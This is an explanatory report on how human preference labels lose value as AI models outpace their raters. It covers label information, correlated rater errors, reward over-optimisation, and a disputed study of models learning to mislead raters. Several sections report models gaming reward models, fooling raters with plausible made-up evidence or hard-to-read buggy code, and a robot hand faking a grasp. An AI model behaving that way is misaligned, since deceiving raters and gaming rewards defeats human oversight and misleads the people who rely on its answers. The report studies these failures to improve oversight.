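# How long human preference data stays useful as AI models overtake their raters

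## What preference data is and how it goes out of date

Preference data is a record of human choices between answers written by an AI model. A human rater reads two or more answers to the same request and marks the best one, and each recorded choice is called a label. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama have all used such labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers raters would favour. RLHF is useful because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one.

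Preference data also depends on the rater being able to tell which answer is better. When reinforcement learning from human feedback spread, people wrote better answers than models did. Within a year or two, models had become far better than people at writing answers, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. How long that advantage can last depends on what a label does in training and what goes wrong as the label ages.

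### From one click to a trained model

A preference record contains a request, the reply a rater chose and the one they rejected. Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread came out flat, and a rater compares two replies. Reply A attributes the problem to old yeast and explains how to test it in warm water, while Reply B lists nine possible causes. The rater chooses A. Sometimes raters also record how strong their preference is. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a scale that Meta's raters used, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure".

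That record helps to train a reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model, swapping the part that predicts the next word for a part that outputs the score. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each reply a positive strength, *a* for reply A and *b* for reply B:

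P(rater prefers A to B) = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick A in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of cases. The reward model's scores are the logarithms of these strengths, so A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

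Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. If the reward model already gave A a 75% chance, the click on A widens the gap between their scores slightly. A click on B would have pushed the scores three times as hard the other way, because the model had given B only a 25% chance. A single label does little, so developers collect many. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For that project, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

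In the last step, the language model writes replies to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. No rater reads these replies. The rater's click about the flat loaf now very slightly influences answers on subjects the rater never saw.

The formula has no term for which reply is actually better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance of a random response, which caps the predicted probability that a rater prefers either reply at 95%. Random errors average out over many labels, but if most raters share a mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference. Rater accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a rater picks the better answer. Measuring it therefore requires ground truth, which is an answer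 known to be right by some means other than the raters being tested.

### Four ways a label ages

| | What has changed | How it shows | Do new labels from the same raters help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The model writes answers unlike those the raters labelled | The reward model predicts raters well on old answers and badly on new ones | Yes |
| Outmatched raters | Raters can no longer tell which answer is better | Accuracy against ground truth sinks towards 50%; raters shown a pair twice reverse themselves at random | No |
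| Misled raters | The model has learned what raters fall for | Approval climbs while results against ground truth stall or drop; raters may agree with each other | No, and they can make it worse |
| Changed tastes or facts | People want something else, or the right answer is now different | Raters shown an old pair again reverse their choice, mostly in one direction | Yes, once the old labels are gone |

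This report is about raters who are outmatched or misled by the models they judge. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) classes both problems as fundamental, meaning that any method that fully solved them would no longer be a form of RLHF. Drift and changed tastes have ordinary remedies, but they can look similar to these problems without close inspection, and someone who confuses them may dismiss a good group of raters.

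Developers noticed early that a reward model can become less accurate as the model it scores changes. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting labels throughout training stopped their system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta's raters delivered more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and the team gathered labels on the latest version's answers before each new round of training. It did so because, according to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers of a kind it has not seen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the same problem within a single training run, where the language model keeps changing but the reward model does not.

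*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta project on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, measured this effect. Its September 2024 reward model predicted raters' choices in 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch but only 57.2% from October's, where chance is 50%. After the team added October's labels, the retrained model reached 72.1% on that batch and still scored 71.5% on September's. So the old labels were sound and the new ones were learnable, and the first model did poorly on October's batch because it had not been trained on the newer conversations. These percentages measure agreement with raters, which is close to the goal for a product meant to be engaging but would not be reassuring in medicine.

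*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) says that preference data "becomes stale as models improve", because the judgments concern answers from older and weaker models. The paper gives this as a reason for its own method, which uses no human labels, but does not measure how fast the data goes stale. In this method, a language model answers a question, then answers a slightly altered version, and the second reply serves as the worse answer to the original question. An AI judge, a model that rates other models' answers, then compares the two and trains on those of its own verdicts that match this ranking. On RewardBench, a test of such judges, this raised Llama 3 70B from 75.4% to 88.3%, compared with 85.6% for the same model trained on 10,000 human annotations. Answering an altered question is an easy way to produce a bad answer, though, and the method leaves open how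 to produce subtler ones.

Old preference labels can become bad examples to imitate once a model improves, which Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, call the stale preference problem. Amazon had human corrections of an older translation system's output, but its newer model already translated better overall than the corrected versions. The labels were still accurate, since each correction did improve on the original. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common method that needs no separate reward model, produced no measurable gain from English to Hindi. The team then tried an objective that tends to make both old versions less likely while keeping the model close to its own current translations. The share of segments passing all seven quality checks rose by 14.9 percentage points, and professional translators found a rise of 13.8 points.

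The gains were in style and fluency, where the corrections followed a house style the model had not mastered. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points. The team had also selected the Hindi corrections for style beforehand; with unfiltered Turkish data, the overall gain was 4.6 points. Old labels thus stayed useful where the human editors still knew something the model did not.

Models can outmatch the people who rate them. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran AI critics over ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless" and found hundreds of errors. New labels from the same people would repeat such oversights, and as raters become less accurate, each label carries less information.

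Disagreement among raters is weak evidence on its own that preference data is going out of date. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched its raters in 80.7% of the comparisons they called significantly different and in 54.7% of those they called negligibly different or unsure. Near-random labels may mean that raters are missing a real difference, or that two good answers are about equally good and the raters have missed nothing.

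Reward models learn what people approve of, and AI models are then trained to produce more of it. This can teach a model to mislead its raters. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp it. A second camera would have exposed the trick, but raters have no such simple check for a confident, fluent and wrong answer on tax law. When a model learns to mislead raters with such answers, they can unanimously approve of a wrong one.

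A flaw in the reward model can look like a failure of the raters. The twelfth version of Meta's chat characters won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic according to the reward model, while the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. That version had learned to score well with the reward model, and Nie and colleagues afterwards kept such win rates below 65%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to watch for this pattern of high reward with weak independent confirmation. Developers can tell the two faults apart by showing the top-scoring answers to raters. If the raters dislike them, the reward model is at fault and fresh labels will fix it. The raters are at fault if they like answers that are wrong when checked against ground truth.

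Preference labels can go out of date when facts or tastes change. A label that favoured the answer with last year's tax threshold is wrong this year, though the rater made no mistake. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences also drift during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. Even a consistent reversal in raters' choices has more than one possible cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push many raters' choices the same way at once. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

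### Doing a task and judging it

Judging work is easier than doing it when the quality shows in the result. This advantage shrinks or disappears when the flaw is somewhere the judge does not know to look. For example, a diner who cannot cook can still tell that the soup is too salty, but not that the chicken was left in a warm kitchen all afternoon.

Christiano and colleagues developed RLHF to teach behaviour that people could recognise even if they couldn't demonstrate it. Their raters compared video clips a second or two long and needed three to five seconds per comparison. Meta's team took a similar approach in 2023. They compared 180 answers written by people with answers from an early version of their model, found that the model's were often competitive, and moved their effort from writing answers to judging them.

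McAleese and colleagues asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to find bugs in model-written code. The contractors could run the code and look things up, and they spent around fifty minutes on each example. AI critics still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted than these reviewers did. The researchers explain that the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, sometimes did not know the software library, and faced some bugs that were hard to see. The researchers also acknowledge that better reviewers surely exist.

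### Three thresholds

"The model has overtaken its raters" can therefore mean several things. The literature has no settled names for them, so the three names below are specific to this report.

The *performance crossover* is the point where the model does the task better than the rater could. The *judging crossover* is the point where an AI judge rates answers more accurately than the rater. The *point of no added value* comes when adding the rater's label to the AI judge's rating no longer improves accuracy. Each point is specific to a task and a rater pool, which is a group of raters of similar skill, such as crowd workers or licensed physicians. The points may also need to be set separately for each aspect of quality, since Amazon's translation model had surpassed the old corrections on most aspects but not on house style.

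These points may fall in different years. The performance crossover depends on how well models and raters write answers, while the judging crossover depends on how well AI judges and raters compare them. A model can therefore write better answers than its raters while every available AI judge still picks the better answer less often than the raters do. An AI judge can also overtake raters first, by spotting errors in work that no model can yet produce. When the question is purely about the rater's own taste, the rater's choice is the ground truth, and an AI judge can at best predict it.

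The judging crossover can come before the point of no added value. For example, an AI judge might be right on 95% of the easy half of comparisons, where it is confident, and 65% of the hard half, where it is not, which makes 80% overall. If the rater is right 70% of the time on both halves, the judging crossover has passed. But a developer who follows the AI judge on the easy half and the rater on the hard half gets 82.5% right, the average of 95% and 70%. Under that rule, the rater stops adding value only when the AI judge's accuracy on the hard half passes 70%, or the rater's drops below 65%.

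In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that their AI critics caught more bugs than the contractors did but also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their work was still worth paying for on that task.

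## What a label is worth as raters become less accurate

A developer can train a good model on labels from raters who pick the better answer in 75% of comparisons, given enough labels. If accuracy drops to 55%, the developer needs about 25 times as many. Below 50%, extra labels usually do harm. The damage from rater errors also depends on whether raters make the same mistakes.

### How much one label reveals

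Suppose a developer has two answers and no idea which is better. That is one bit of uncertainty, the same as an unseen coin toss. A label from a perfect rater removes all of it, and a label from someone who is guessing removes none. For a rater of accuracy *p*, the amount removed is:

information per label = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy, H(p), is the uncertainty that remains after the developer reads the label. The information in a label falls much faster than the rater's accuracy. When accuracy drops from 75% to 60%, the label loses about 85% of its information.

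| Rater accuracy | Bits per label | Labels needed, compared with raters at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.4 times |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 6 times |
| 55% | 0.007 | 25 times |
| 51% | 0.0003 | 625 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column comes from an argument about averages. If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the average over many labels from raters with accuracy p is about 2p − 1, which is 0.5 for raters at 75% and 0.1 for raters at 55%. Random scatter in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many labels to detect. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)².

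*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same rate for a version of direct preference optimisation that corrects for noise. It proves that the trained model's shortfall is at most of the order of 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n), where ε is the share of labels flipped at random, n is the number of labels and d is the number of parameters to learn. If raters are correct with probability p, so that ε = 1 − p, n must grow as 1/(2p − 1)² to keep the shortfall constant. The proof covers a simplified model and assumes that the errors are random and that the developer knows the error rate.

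Anyone who pays raters can use these ratios to compare prices. If physicians who are right 75% of the time charge $6 a label, a crowd worker who is right 60% of the time is worth hiring only for less than about $1 a label. The value of a label can differ much more between existing public preference datasets, since the estimated share of noisy labels in them ranges from 1.4% to 47.8%, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

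The information formula is symmetrical around 50% accuracy. A rater who is always wrong provides a full bit per label, because a developer who knew this could reverse every choice. Without ground truth, the developer doesn't know the rater is wrong and trains on the labels as they are.

### Taking a vote

Developers often pay several people to label the same pair and keep the majority choice. If five independent raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three (34.6%), four (25.9%) or all five (7.8%) are right. Matching one rater who is right 75% of the time takes eleven of these raters.

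Eleven is more than the factor of six in the table because a majority verdict treats a 3–2 split and a 5–0 sweep alike. Five labels from these raters on five different pairs carry about 0.15 bits in total, while the majority verdict of five labels on a single pair carries about 0.10. If the labels are going into a reward model and new pairs are cheap, it is usually better to put each label on a different pair.

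The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and approaches certainty, if the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Raters also share guidelines, and often have the same gaps in their knowledge.

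Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli gave nine AI judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. At that correlation, nine judges amount to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would amount to only 2.6. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8% accurate. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

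Kohli lists higher figures for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share would have counted as correct. The experiment therefore can't show how often human raters make the same mistake.

Adding a different kind of rater helps more than adding another of the same kind. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, 21 configurations of AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Similarly, a developer with five crowd workers judging answers about medicines would probably gain more from adding one pharmacist than from adding five more crowd workers.

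### Closer answers or less perceptive raters

Rater accuracy can fall because good answers have come to differ less, or because raters see less of the difference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that covers both cases. It divides the gap between the two answers' scores by a noise scale, here called *s*:

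P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / s))

With s = 1, this is the formula from the previous section, and a gap of 1.1 gives the better answer a 75% chance of being preferred. That chance falls to 63% if the model improves until its answers are only 0.55 apart, or if the gap stays at 1.1 and the raters' noise doubles. Because the chance depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, we cannot tell from the labels alone which of these has happened.

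A wrong choice matters less when the answers have converged, because the gap between them is smaller. The average loss per comparison, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the gap, starts at 0.28. It falls to 0.20 when the answers converge and rises to 0.40 when the raters become noisier. A developer who sees accuracy fall from 75% to 63% therefore needs pairs with a known gap to find out whether the loss is shrinking or growing.

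How much signal a label carries also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare images from four current models. Judgments of typography and spatial accuracy carried roughly twice as much signal as judgments of colour harmony. A developer would therefore need more labels to learn designers' preferences about colour harmony than about typography or spatial accuracy.

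Raters also misclick or lose concentration. If these errors reverse a random share η of labels, the probability P that a label favors the better answer becomes P + (1 − 2P)η (*ROPO*, 2024). With η at 10%, a 75% probability falls to 70%.

Both kinds of noise pull the probability of picking the better answer towards 50%, but neither can push it below 50% as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. A rater who picks the better answer 30% of the time must therefore be misjudging the gap between the answers. In the formula with s = 1, such a rater behaves as if the better answer were 0.85 points worse than the other.

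### When labels turn harmful

Suppose raters compare pairs of programs and pick the better one 75% of the time when the other has a visible flaw, such as crashing on opening. When the flaw is hidden, such as a security hole in tidy-looking code, they pick the better one only 30% of the time, because the flawed program tends to look more polished.

Suppose raters are right on 75% of pairs without hidden flaws and 30% of pairs with them. If 20% of pairs have hidden flaws, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66. If 80% do, it falls to 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.39, even though the raters are just as skilled. Training alone can cause this shift because it removes the flaws that raters punish and leaves the ones they miss.

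Voting makes the problem worse once hidden flaws are common. The table assumes that raters make independent choices within each type of pair.

| Pairs with hidden flaws | One rater | Majority of five | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 75% | 80% |
| 33% | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| 50% | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| 80% | 39% | 31% | 20% |

In the second row, each rater is right 60% of the time, but no group can do better than 67%, because a majority is nearly always wrong about the hidden flaws. If the errors were random across all pairs, a large enough group would be right almost every time.

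The last column also describes a model that learns perfectly from the labels and can tell the two types of pair apart. Of 1,000 labels on visible crashes, about 750 favour the working program, so the model learns to prefer it every time and becomes more accurate than the raters. Of 1,000 labels on hidden security holes, about 700 favour the insecure program. The model learns to prefer that program every time, so it is wrong even on the 30% that the raters got right. A model can therefore be more accurate than its raters when their errors are random, but it copies systematic errors and may make them more consistent.

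Real mistakes tend to be systematic. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) attribute the errors of hurried people and small AI models to faulty reasoning and social biases, which repeat from one label to the next.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested what happens as feedback goes from helpful to misleading. They trained a small model to write Python programs and corrupted the verdicts of the program that checked its work. They measured the checker's quality by J, the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of incorrect programs it accepts. For a rater who compares two answers with accuracy p and no position bias, J equals 2p − 1.

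| J | Equivalent rater accuracy | Problems solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 14.6% or 16.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 45% | 0.16% |

The model solved about 12.8% of problems before training. Training on useless feedback left that rate roughly unchanged, while slightly misleading feedback eliminated nearly all of the model's ability. At J = 0.3, the model did worse when trained with a checker that accepted many bad programs than with one that rejected many good programs, which is a bad sign for raters whose main weakness is missing flaws.

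In Rad and colleagues' theory, if J is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't stop it, so longer training can make up for them. Training in the experiment stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind. The experiment also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would have halted the collapse partway.

Some labels can be unsafe even when the average J is above zero. In the program example with 20% hidden flaws, J is 0.32 overall but −0.4 on the pairs with hidden flaws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar pattern with real software tests that were too lenient. Training on them did not increase the overall share of wrong programs, but close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.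 Developers should therefore measure rater accuracy separately for each type of flaw, especially the types that raters are likely to miss.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

One version of Meta's chat characters scored well on the reward model while user engagement fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it can happen even when every label is correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements.

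Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the team needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. As they optimised language models against these smaller models, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

The curve depends on how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Researchers measure this with the KL divergence, which compares how probable each answer is before and after optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows:

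best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5.

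Random error in the reward model's scores cannot produce this fall by itself. Gao and colleagues modeled the score as true quality plus independent noise. If the two are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, and true quality keeps rising with the score. For quality to fall, the reward model must make consistent errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, it might have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

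More labels raised the peak and reduced the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the result substantially, but training on the same labels four times was no better than training on them once.

Later work found over-optimisation in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that over-optimisation can begin before training has gone through the data once.

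Gao and colleagues expected fresh labels to help but did not test this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training, again with a gold model as the rater. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below its starting level. By the fourth round, the score stayed above that level. Some over-optimisation remained, however, and most methods gained little after the third round.

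The best results came from pooling the labels from every round and restarting each time from the original language model. Using only the newest labels did worse, which is a reason to keep old labels that are still correct when new ones arrive. Restarting mattered because a language model that had already been over-optimised was hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much improvement a given number of labels can support. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

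√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K is the smaller term, further optimisation helps. When log M is smaller, only more labels help, and they help slowly. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about a quarter. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results closely followed the predicted growth with M.

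The growth kept roughly the same form after Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The remaining accuracy of 66.4% was almost the same as that of the raters in the example with 20% hidden flaws. But Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses labels on pairs of similar quality, where a mistake matters little, and it never makes the worse answer more likely to be chosen.

Random errors in a large store of labels may therefore do little harm. By the sample-size rule, 300,000 labels at 55% accuracy are about as useful as 12,000 at 75%. Putting both numbers into the square-root formula suggests a loss of only about a seventh of the achievable gain. The estimate is rough because it combines two results with different assumptions, and it does not apply to systematic errors.

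Gao et al., Wolf et al. and Aouad et al. each used a gold model to define a good answer. Its labels could be noisy, but hidden flaws could not make them wrong, because whichever answer the gold model preferred counted as better. Gao et al. name this as the main limitation of their work, since real raters can approve of an answer that only looks right.

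## Testing raters on answers that are already known

To find out whether raters still judge a model well, a developer can give them answers whose quality it already knows. In the most complete published experiment of this kind, some raters did worse than chance when judging answers from a model trained with RLHF. Other researchers later found serious faults in that model's training.

### Running the test

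The test needs tasks whose answers can be checked without the raters, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, or answering a question about a long contract when the relevant page is already known. For each task, the developer samples the current model several times and keeps one right answer and one wrong one. Raters see the pair in random order, mixed in with their ordinary work, with the usual time limit and pay. The developer repeats the test with fresh answers for each new version of the model, because spotting an older version's mistakes is weak evidence that raters can spot the new one's.

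The number of pairs depends on how close the raters are to guessing. To tell raters of accuracy *p* from people tossing coins, a developer needs about:

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 0.98 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The test needs about 30 pairs if raters are right 75% of the time, about 190 if they are right 60% of the time, and about 780 if they are right 55% of the time. The pairs must all be different, because five raters judging the same 38 pairs also produce 190 labels but tend to get the same ones wrong.

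Detecting a decline in rater accuracy from one model version to the next takes more pairs than measuring accuracy for a single version. Distinguishing 75% accuracy from 65% requires about 330 pairs per version, and distinguishing 75% from 70% requires about 1,250. A developer who tests 200 pairs per version would miss a drop from 75% to 65% about four times in ten. Each type of flaw that matters also needs its own sample.

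### Raters before and after a model's training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test on two tasks. Their raters judged single answers as right or wrong instead of comparing pairs.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The raters were 35 Upwork freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

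In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The answer key was a set of tests for each problem, 34 on average.

The researchers had already dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial round, and they paid more for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones ($3 rather than $1.50 in the reading task). Ordinary labelling projects can't pay for correctness, because nobody knows which labels are correct. These raters had probably been picked and paid more carefully than most.

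Each rater judged answers from a small language model either before or after RLHF, without knowing which. For the reading task, the team trained the model against two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' replies. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

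| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct answers barely changed. In programming, approval and the raters' error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approval must have gone to programs that didn't work. A developer who tracked only approval would have thought the model was steadily improving.

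The decline was widespread. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result was barely statistically significant because there were only ten programmers. The raters were still trying. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

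The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. In the reading task, the untrained model's argument sometimes started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other, while the trained model's argument was consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible. In programming, the trained model's code was denser and had fewer separate functions, so raters gave up reading it and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the key. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the tests in the key and was easier to reject.

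Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words, but the readers had three minutes. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. The reading results therefore apply to hurried raters, and a developer with such raters could test, before replacing them, whether more time restores their accuracy.

### Why wrong approvals matter most

An overall error rate can hide the most damaging errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches none of the mistakes. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer avoid this problem because the rater has to reject one. Tests that use single answers need to report the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, separately. Collecting enough wrong answers can take a lot of work, since a model that errs 5% of the time has to write about 3,800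 answers to produce 190 wrong ones.

When a rater approves a bad answer, training makes answers like it more common, whereas rejecting a good answer means the model misses a chance to learn from it. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, lenient checking did more harm than strict checking.

As a control, to test whether the flawed rewards were to blame, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers, rewarding only correct choices and programs that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, because it had not been rewarded for arguing well, and raters tended to mark themselves unsure. In programming, raters' confidence became a better guide to whether the program worked. The earlier models had become misleading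 because their rewards reflected the raters' weaknesses, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll criticise this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training code cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and they estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were never given the passage. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the language model could learn little except how to sound plausible.

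The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the earlier pattern, in which reward rose while correctness stalled or fell, disappeared. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore looks fragile. The faults were milder in the programming tasks. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged the dense code that confused raters.

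*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers also shorten texts in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check long documents. The original paper mentioned neither point and presented its method as standard practice, so the critics have the stronger argument here.

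But the critics repeated only the model training, in one of the three settings and without human raters. The finding that people approved 65.1% of one model's wrong answers in three minutes still stands, though the critique undermines the claim that ordinary, well-run RLHF produces such a model. The experiment is good evidence that raters can get worse at judging answers while approval rises, but it doesn't reliably show how often or how fast this happens.

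### Experts and skilled outsiders

The choice of rater can matter as much as the material being judged. An early measure of this came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted questions that a clever outsider could not answer by searching the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% even with web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

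These people were answering questions, not judging a model's answers, but their scores can be roughly converted. If a person guesses whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 34% means they know about 12% of the answers. Shown one right and one wrong answer, that person would pick the right one about 56% of the time (12% known, plus half of the remaining 88%). The same calculation gives about 77% for experts. By the rule in the previous section, it would take roughly 20 outsiders' labels to match one expert's. The conversion ignores the model's explanation, which might help a rater spot an error or, as in the reading task, make the rater less likely to notice it.

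OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported in September 2024 that o1 was the first model to outscore experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed models from several companies above 93%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

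Comparing these scores with the experts' 65% is unfair to the experts. Artificial Analysis lists that figure and the outsiders' 34% alongside the Diamond scores, but both come from the full question set. Diamond includes only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three outsiders got right. OpenAI's comparison is sounder because OpenAI recruited experts to answer the Diamond questions. It dates the performance crossover for that task and those experts, but not the judging crossover, because nobody asked the experts to grade o1's answers.

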